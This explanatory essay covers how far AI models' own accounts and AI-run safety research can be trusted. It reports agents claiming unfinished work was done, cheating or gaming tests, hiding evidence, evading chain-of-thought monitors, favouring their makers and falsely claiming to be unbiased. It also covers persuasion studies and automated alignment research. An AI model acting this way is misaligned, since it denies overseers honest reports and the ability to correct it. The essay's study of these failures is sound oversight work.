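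### One researcher's experience with newer models

Newer models are far more capable, but people also give them far harder tasks. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that when he gave AI agents long, difficult tasks, they often stopped early and claimed to have finished. They also played down problems and took shortcuts that they did not report.

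For instance, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that its parts could run without waiting for one another and a user could interrupt them. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and it never added the interruptions. The existing tests all passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the rewrite, it said it hadn't.

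He found this typical. The models usually admitted a fault when he asked about it directly, but didn't volunteer it. He had not seen them lie in a clear and obviously intentional way, with one partial exception. When he set up an agent so that it could stop only after declaring that it had thoroughly completed the task, it sometimes declared this when it wasn't true.

Asking another AI to review the work helped, but the reviewers often believed what the first AI had written about itself. This occasionally happened even when he had told a reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that had taken place. Some agents that launched their own reviewers gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. Reviewers' scores could also be a poor guide to progress, because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. In one case, he asked a model to combine several agents' approaches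 to raising a score. One approach was blatant cheating, but the model's summary did not make this clear, and he wasted time having it build on the result. The model acknowledged the cheating as soon as he asked.

Selection for work that impresses reviewers can happen during use as well as in training. Greenblatt saw more cheating when he ran several attempts at a task and kept the best one, which favours whatever impresses the reviewer. He also found that reviewers were worse at judging a project if its agents had already been using reviews to decide what to work on. He estimates that tailoring reviewers and instructions to the faults he had seen solved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and 50% of another.

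This is one researcher's experience, mostly with two models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He quantified very little, and his use of the models was unusual in that he often left them to work alone on jobs at the limit of their ability. He says that people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming probably see less of this. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less. He attributes the faults to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training, but he has no direct evidence for this and concedes that some of them may be plain incompetence.

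He gives about a 70% chance that within a year these behaviours will be much rarer, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that they will have virtually disappeared. Both estimates are for tasks about as hard for future models as his tasks were for these two models. But he thinks something similar will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

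### Tests that no model can pass honestly

Testers can measure false claims of success by giving a model impossible tasks. Any claim to have completed one must be false, so the measurement doesn't depend on a judge's skill. Developers report some of these results in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for scheming, ran the test and found no deceptive actions in its other tests of covert behaviour.

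Anthropic counts something different, namely how often a model tries to cheat the tests that are supposed to check its code. The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces these rates from the card:

| Model | Attempted to cheat by default | Attempted to cheat when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
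| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, so each may come from only 40 attempts. If so, the differences in the default column could easily be chance, but the fall from 37.5% to 12.5% between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 probably is not. Opus 4.7 seems to obey an instruction not to cheat much more often than Opus 4.6, but to be no less likely to cheat without one. Such instructions had not always reduced cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that in a test with impossible tasks on a computer screen, Opus 4.6 cheated 24.0% of the time by default and 31.6% of the time when told not to. The rates for Mythos Preview were 13.3% and 3.8%, respectively.

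Later models have not clearly improved. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. METR's estimates of its time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how the cheating was treated, and METR considered none of them reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more prone than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in programming tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties", but this does not show whether the earlier ones remain.

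None of these tests compares a model before and after training, so they cannot show that training caused the cheating. The faults they cover are also easy to catch because the testers knew in advance that the task was impossible, whereas a customer with a real job for the AI usually doesn't know whether it can be done.

### Whether customers will get these faults fixed

Companies lose money when their products claim to have finished work that they have not done, because customers complain or switch to a competitor. AI companies also need honest work from the agents that help build their next models, so they have reason to fix the problem. This pressure may already be part of why Opus 4.7 responds better to instructions. Greenblatt expects fairly quick improvement in the faults that are easier to notice and measure, even without special effort on safety.

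But a customer can only complain about a fault she discovers. If an agent writes a payroll program that crashes, she will know by the end of the month. If she asks the agent why sales fell last year, it may give her a plausible but wrong explanation. If she changes her prices in response and sales recover for some unrelated reason, she will probably rate the answer highly. A developer who then trains on her rating will be rewarding an error that she, like other judges, failed to notice.

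The benefit to safety research therefore depends on how companies fix the visible faults. They might collect better training data for commercially important tasks that are easy to check, which Greenblatt thinks would do little for safety research. They might instead find general methods that make a model try equally hard at everything, including work that nobody can grade, which he thinks would mostly solve the problem if the models were not scheming. Overall, he expects commercial pressure to help, perhaps a lot, but not enough for the most confusing research tasks.

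If developers fix only the errors that people see, the remaining errors could become more dangerous. In the diagram-drawing experiment, people used an AI tool less when they saw it make more errors. With fewer visible errors, people would rely on the tool more, and the hidden errors would be as common as before.

Some evidence supports the more hopeful view. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct rather than for seeming correct, it became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. However, they showed this only on the kind of task they could grade. To test whether the benefit extends to hard-to-check tasks, a developer would need some whose answers experts had already established, slowly and at great expense, and would have to keep those answers out of training. Greenblatt thinks developers will eventually need difficult tests of roughly this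 sort. Customers are unlikely to ask for them, because the tests would reveal faults that customers don't know about.

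## AI systems that argue for their own trustworthiness

Someone who cannot judge a piece of AI work can ask the system that produced it. This worked fairly well for Greenblatt, whose models usually admitted a fault when he asked about it directly, but he was asking about code he could open and check. A release team would like to ask the broader question of whether the model is safe, and the team cannot confirm that answer by inspecting a file.

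Suppose the team thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is trustworthy, and the model then says that it is. This is weak evidence because an untrustworthy model can say the same thing, just as a dishonest model can pass an honesty test if it knows it is being tested. If 99% of trustworthy models and 95% of untrustworthy ones would make the claim, then 792 out of 800 trustworthy models and 190 out of 200 untrustworthy ones would make it. The chance that the model is trustworthy therefore rises only from 80% to 792 / 982, or about 80.7%.

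An admission would tell the team much more. Only 8 trustworthy models and 10 untrustworthy ones would say that people should not trust them, so the chance would fall from 80% to 44%. (All these numbers are invented.)

An untrustworthy model may claim to be trustworthy without lying, because it may have a flaw that it cannot detect, much as a person can sincerely deny being biased. A long, well-organised argument for the model's safety is evidence of safety only if trustworthy models are better than untrustworthy ones at producing such arguments. Even if they aren't, the argument may persuade the team overseeing the model.

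### How persuasive current systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

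| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

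The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

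The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Groups that made more claims persuaded people more, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. People were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many false claims the persuader had made.

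The shift in opinion from talking to an AI had mostly faded five to ten months later, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on donations.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much of the same team, tested what makes a model persuasive by having 76,977 people each talk with one of 19 models. Models told to provide facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

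These gains often came with lower accuracy. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team also trained a reward model to pick the replies most likely to change people's minds. Using it made open-source models about 2.3 points more persuasive but cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. However, a model explicitly told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. The errors therefore look like a by-product of making so many claims, and an honest system might be nearly as persuasive.

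### Would this work on an overseer?

Members of a release team should be harder to persuade than the people in these experiments, because they know the subject, have more than 14 minutes, can demand evidence and know that they are dealing with an AI. They are also judging a factual claim, whereas opinions about policy depend partly on values. But the AI persuaded people by making more claims than they could check, and a safety report may contain thousands of claims.

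*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) comes closer to the overseer's problem because its questions had right answers. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. For the first four, some had an AI that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues then measured how often the AI persuaded participants on the fifth.

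When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% for the AI that had been right and 48% for the one that had been wrong, so having been wrong did not make an AI less persuasive.

The questions were so hard that people in a preliminary test got 47% right, below the 50% expected from guessing. Experts might have noticed a bad adviser sooner, but experts in AI safety seldom get the feedback that made the difference in this study. For example, a developer may never find out whether a model's claim that it would behave the same way unobserved was true.

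Nobody seems to have run the most direct experiment, in which a model argues to people for its own safety and researchers know whether it is right. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) uses similar material. In one scenario, a tool for detecting models that deliberately underperform has given disappointing results, and AI models argue over whether the tool or the experiment is at fault. One model argues for the correct answer and others for the wrong one. The judge is another AI, so the study cannot show how people would respond.

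### What models say about their makers

There is more evidence about how models discuss AI companies when nobody has asked them to persuade. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked for each model's view, including whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more. AI judges scored how favourable the answers were. Finke and Casper then estimated how much more favourable each company's models were to their own maker, after adjusting for how critical each model was in general and how bad each story was.

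On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (the most extreme favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear effect. Biases this small would be hard to notice in a single conversation. The results do not show what caused them. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, or it might cause the bias by accident, for example by training them on its employees' writing. Finke and Casper also consider the possibility that models developed the tendency on their own.

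In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had a user ask AI models for the probability that the AI bubble would burst within five years, while mentioning a possible investment in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected their estimate.

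Models may also favour AI in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeatedly rank AI first when people ask for recommendations in several areas of life. Together, these studies give some reason to discount models' statements about their makers or their industry. None of the studies tested models' answers about their own safety, where the bias could be larger, smaller or absent.

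### Testimony that someone can check

An AI system's statements in its own defense are stronger evidence when other evidence could contradict them. Suppose a model is accused of deleting a file and replies that a scheduled clean-up program deleted it at 2:14 a.m., which someone can check in the log. If such explanations turned out to be true for 95% of trustworthy models and 40% of untrustworthy ones, confirming the explanation would raise an 80% probability that the model is trustworthy to about 90%. An untrustworthy model could still choose which true things to mention, so it is better for people to choose the questions.

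Logs don't record whether a model would deceive its users, but researchers can look for evidence in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. It is unclear how far models can report on that activity themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes four conditions for real introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would produce a different report. This dependence must be internal, which rules out a model that merely reads its own earlier output. The model must also register the state before putting it into words. A model that calls itself a "transformer-based language model", for example, may be right only because its developers trained it to say so.

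Researchers can test for this kind of dependence by altering a model's internal activity while leaving the visible text unchanged. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that such changes affected the model's statements about itself. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are more sceptical in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. The models they tested could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from changes to the input, so they may detect only that something is odd.

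*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on model introspection mixed. In one experiment, a model that had learned to predict its own behaviour seemed to draw on information that an outside observer would not have. In another, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

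Researchers can also create cases where they know the truth. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make choices for fictional characters whose preferences the researchers had set. With enough of this training, models could describe those preferences accurately, although nobody had trained them to describe anything. The internal processes behind the choices and the reports were more alike in models that reported accurately than in models that reported inaccurately.

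This similarity could help developers tell whether a report reflects what drives a model's choices. But the similarity was found in a simple, artificial setting. A claim like "I would never deceive you" is very different from "This character prefers cheap flats" (an invented example), and developers have no known answer to test it against.

Betley and colleagues found a way to test whether a model's claim to be unbiased is true. They asked the model for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told it that money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. They set the threshold at the model's usual answer, so an unbiased model's estimates would fall on the good-cause side about half the time. GPT-5.6's estimates did so 58% of the time, compared with about 90% for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini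 3.1 Pro.

In one run, an estimate below 40 million would benefit a good cause, and Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million. Along the way, it called 48 million "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". Some other models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen, often said openly that they were aiming to benefit the good cause.

Betley and colleagues developed their tests mainly on Claude Opus models, which probably makes those models look worse than others, and they warn against using the results to rank models. The task is artificial, but it shows that a model can repeatedly claim to be unbiased when it is not, and that people may need many runs to find out.

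### Good behaviour when the model recognises a test

If the release team discounts a model's statements about itself and relies on its behaviour instead, good behaviour is still weak evidence when the model may know it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Their benchmark measures how well each model detects tests and how recognisable each test is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

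A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a difference of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests.

But Betley and colleagues found that labelling the giraffe question as an evaluation made models less biased on average. Finke and Casper found that, among the four companies with a clear effect, the newest and most capable models favoured their makers least. This may be real progress, but they point out that newer models may also be better at recognising a test. If every model recognises a test, good behaviour in it could be no better evidence of trustworthiness than the model's own claims.

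### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Overseers can check this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of misconduct that do not appear in the answer. This works only if the chain of thought contains those signs. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* mentions a 2025 paper in which several OpenAI researchers and others called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

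OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

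OpenAI emphasises that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. However, the LessWrong forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card as reporting a decline on OpenAI's standard monitoring tests too.

OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depend partly on reading the model's reasoning, the drop could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that monitors catch less of its misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitors catch 80 of them. They would flag Astra 40 times if it misbehaved in 50 tasks and they still caught 80%, or if it misbehaved in 80 tasks and they caught only half.

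OpenAI says its results show the need for ways to audit alignment besides reading a model's reasoning. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about competitors taking similar designs further, until people cannot read a model's reasoning at all.

### Reasons to listen anyway

A team that ignored everything a model said about itself would lose useful information. If a monitor wrongly flags an honest model, the model may be able to point to the log entry that clears it. The team would also miss the model's admissions, which in the opening example were far more informative than its assurances.

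*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that people should treat an AI's judgement as one reason among others, and should not let it replace their own reasons. It also warns that unfounded scepticism leads people to reject judgements better than their own. Lange proposes that people defer by default to a system that has proved more reliable than they are, unless the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, there are signs of systematic bias, an equally reliable source disagrees, or they have evidence that the system probably did not consider.

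By these standards, people should not defer to a model about its own safety. Nobody has validated any model as a judge of that question, and the studies of AI companies and giraffes suggest that some models are biased on related questions. People can still weigh a model's arguments by the evidence that supports them.

Proposals to have AI systems debate each other depend on something like the assumption that honest systems persuade people more easily than dishonest ones. Jones and colleagues found only limited evidence for this. Arguing for the truth helped advisers only when participants were already very confident in their answers.

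Overseers can make it harder for a system to persuade them of something false. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning that people read before talking to a persuasive model. Such a warning helps an overseer only if it makes her doubt false claims more than true ones. A team could also limit the system to a few claims at a time and check each one before hearing more. This limit would do little to hinder an honest system, because it could present its best evidence first.

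It also helps to ask a model about faults. "Which parts of this did you not finish?" is a better question than "Is this finished?" because it invites the model to admit a fault, which is the most informative kind of answer. But if a model is penalised in training whenever it admits a fault, it may learn to stop admitting them, and developers could then infer very little from its silence.

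## Using AI systems to assess the safety of AI systems

A release team that can't rely on a model's account of its own safety could have a different model, one it already trusts, test the new model, read the transcripts and write the report. AI companies already do some of this. Many researchers hope that AI systems will carry out most of the research on making AI safe, which they call automated alignment research.

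The main attraction of using AI systems to assess AI safety is speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that AI will accelerate the development of more capable AI while safety research still depends on a small number of slow humans. The humans would probably run out of time unless the safety problem turns out to be easy or companies hold back.

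### How the plan would work

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe the plan in terms of a series of AI agents. A developer first builds Agent 0, which can help with research, and confirms that it isn't scheming. Human researchers and many copies of Agent 0 then study its successor, Agent 1, and produce a safety assessment, meaning an estimate of the chance that Agent 1 isn't scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the developer puts Agent 1 to work on assessing Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, so that the predecessor is capable of studying it.

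At first, the agents would write code, run experiments and monitor other models, while people chose the goals and decided what the results meant. Later, the agents would also propose research directions, invent measures of safety and put together the assessments. People would then be more like a funding body that reads its scientists' reports.

In each assessment, people have to determine whether Agent 1 is safe to use and whether they can judge its research well enough to rely on it when they assess Agent 2.

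Mistakes could accumulate over a series of assessments. If each assessment had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row were right would be about 60%. The real figure could be higher if later agents catch earlier mistakes, or lower if an agent with an undetected flaw does worse research on its successor.

### A circle or a chain

Suppose a carpenter suspects that her ruler has shrunk. If she checks it against another ruler from the same batch, which has shrunk by the same amount, the two will agree. She needs a ruler whose length has been verified in some other way. Workshops do this by checking each gauge against a better one, in a chain that ends at a national standard.

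Trust in AI research is circular if the only reason to believe Agent 1's report about Agent 2 is the opinion of Agent 1, Agent 2 or another copy of the same model. Trust is better founded if an outside check could have exposed bad judgement at each step, such as a test whose answer people already knew. If all the evidence would have looked the same had Agent 1's judgement been poor, it can't show that the judgement was good, just as comparing two rulers from the same batch can't reveal an error they share.

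In the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, an essay by the safety researcher Joshua Clymer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of plans like this one, asked how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones can end up with an AI whose arguments they are right to trust. When developers can't verify a system's answers, Yudkowsky argues, the system learns in training to exploit the flaws in their judgement. He imagines a foundation that is groundlessly confident in its forecast of when advanced AI will arrive and trains a model on its own essays and ratings. It is hard to see how that model would learn to tell the foundation it was wrong.

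### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

A recent example of the circle is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

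*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July 2026 internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude researched how the company carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and separate Claude evaluators then assigned the levels.

If Claude tends to exaggerate its own role, the Claude that researched the tasks and the Claudes that rated them may all do so, and their agreement would not reveal this. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, the upward trend is more believable than the exact level, because a constant bias could hardly turn a flat trend into a rise from 1% to 26%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The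 company also plans to have independent evaluators monitor its key metrics.

People could break this circle by rating just 400 of the tasks, chosen at random, without seeing Claude's ratings. If the true share were 26%, their estimate would usually fall within about 4 percentage points of it.

But evidence from people can also be poor. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of problems with the survey's sample size, questions and framing.

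### Why the mistakes could be hard to see

People can check Claude's ratings because they can look up who did what. Much of safety research is harder to check. A developer can't safely give a powerful model a real chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, the model's internal activity or the behaviour of weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much these substitutes reveal about what the powerful model would do if it had that chance.

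Experts have made such judgements badly before. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 eventually changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physicists can usually tolerate mistakes like this because later experiments expose them. In AI safety, people might discover the mistake by releasing a dangerous model.

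They expect AI research to go wrong in two ways. An individual result may contain an error that nobody notices, or the results may all be sound while the safety assessment combines them badly. Human research has both problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI research could be harder to spot:

1. Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss.
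2. AI systems may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model that is taking it.
3. Agents that share weights, training and data tend to make the same mistakes.
4. Agents can produce so much research that people lose track of which results depend on which others.
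5. The case for the safety of a very capable system might rest on ideas that people can't follow.

These problems can arise without sabotage, so even a perfect detector of scheming would not solve them. Agents may also start to invent the measures that other agents optimize, and a flaw in one measure would then affect every study that used it.

Some of the five reasons could also make mistakes easier to notice or correct. A strange mistake may stand out more than an ordinary one, and developers can correct a mistake that all copies of a model share by fixing it once. Bowkis and colleagues explain how the plan could fail without anyone noticing, but they leave open how likely this is and don't measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research.

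### Ten reassuring papers

To show how sound results can combine into a bad assessment, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming. All ten depend on the same theory of how AI models behave. The example has no numbers, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose each paper has a 90% chance of looking reassuring if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't. One reassuring paper then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. If the papers are independent, ten of them multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

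Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every paper would look reassuring whether or not the model was safe. The ten papers together then multiply the odds by only

(0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2) ≈ 2.4

If a team starts out 80% confident that the model is safe and treats the papers as independent, it will conclude that the chance of the model being unsafe is about 1 in 236,000. The correct figure is about 1 in 11.

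More papers would not help, as the multipliers for different numbers of papers show:

| Reassuring papers | Independent | 1% chance that the shared theory is wrong | 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 35 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 13 | 1.5 |

In the last column, twenty reassuring papers are weaker evidence than three. Even a safe model should produce a disappointing paper about one time in ten, so a long run of reassuring papers suggests that they would have looked good whether or not the model was safe. If safe models never produced disappointing papers, the multiplier would not fall as reassuring papers accumulated, but it still could not exceed 1 / 0.2 = 5.

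A team with ten such papers should therefore spend its time testing the theory. If testing reduced the chance that the theory is wrong from 20% to 1%, the same ten papers would multiply the odds by 35.

In this example the team knows what the papers have in common, but in practice it often wouldn't. Comparing papers two at a time isn't enough to find out, because three results can be connected even when no two of them are. For instance, if you toss two fair coins and write on a card whether they match, seeing just one of the coins or the card doesn't help you guess either of the others, but seeing any two lets you work out the third.

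The connections can also change. Several papers might assume that a model can't interfere with its own training. This could be true of every model so far but false of the next one, and all those papers would then become unreliable at the same time. A team could simplify the problem by asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but the team would then have to trust the agent's choice.

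### What automated researchers have achieved

The most encouraging evidence comes from an Anthropic study of August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small models that anyone can download. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about half an hour, received a score on several benchmarks and tried again.

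To find out whether the improvements were real, Chen and colleagues measured each fault with a second benchmark that the agents never saw. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten faults. Chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. These people had up to eight hours to propose a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck will have made it look somewhat better than it was.

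The fixes may have damaged the models' general abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged these abilities, but their tests could detect only a large drop. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Each drop could be due to chance, but a drop in all ten cases suggests a real effect.

The benchmarks and the hidden data gave this research an anchor outside the agents. Other parts of the study were more circular. Claude Opus 4.8 also approved the agents' code and looked for cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged the final open-ended audits. A blind spot common to Claude models could have affected all of these checks. (The monitoring did catch cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods. Mostly an agent had run the same method again in the hope of a luckier score.)

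Many of the 1,601 methods were also similar. On sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following the same earlier paper. On power-seeking, 95% used one general type of training. This is not surprising, because the agents had read the same literature and could see one another's results, but it shows how quickly a large body of AI research can come to depend on a single approach.

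Another experiment closely resembled the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on an index of general capability. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version Sonnet 5 produced scored 65% on an automated alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

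Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that can't be scored automatically. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on research of that kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers.

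The reviewers rejected both agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, solved nearly all the technical problems they met and started with ideas much like the human researchers' own. But one agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tested a few signals inside a model, found that they failed and concluded that no such signal would work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". An agent could make the same mistake in safety research by looking for deception in a few ways, finding none and declaring the model honest.

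The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents' own reviewer didn't recommend acceptance in any round of revision. This may be because AI systems can already judge research better than they can do it, or because the reviewer would reject any paper. Kirgis and colleagues can't rule out the second explanation because they had no good papers to show the reviewer. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

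Two papers are a very small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models and more papers. So far, the two studies suggest that AI agents are good at improving a score but much worse at interpreting results, which safety assessments depend on most.

### Starting with work that people can check

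Carlsmith thinks that skill at checkable research could be enough to get started. He sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In the first, people try to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. The second is ordinary science, in which people can test claims by experiment or check the mathematics. The third is what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, in which people can only think about a claim and argue over it. People have a good record of judging ordinary science, but they still disagree about much conceptual research.

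A lot of safety research is experimental, so Carlsmith would automate that part first. The automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work, including ways for people to judge arguments they don't fully understand. He argues that this isn't circular, and compares it to building an AI system that can do physics, which wouldn't require people to do a lot of physics themselves.

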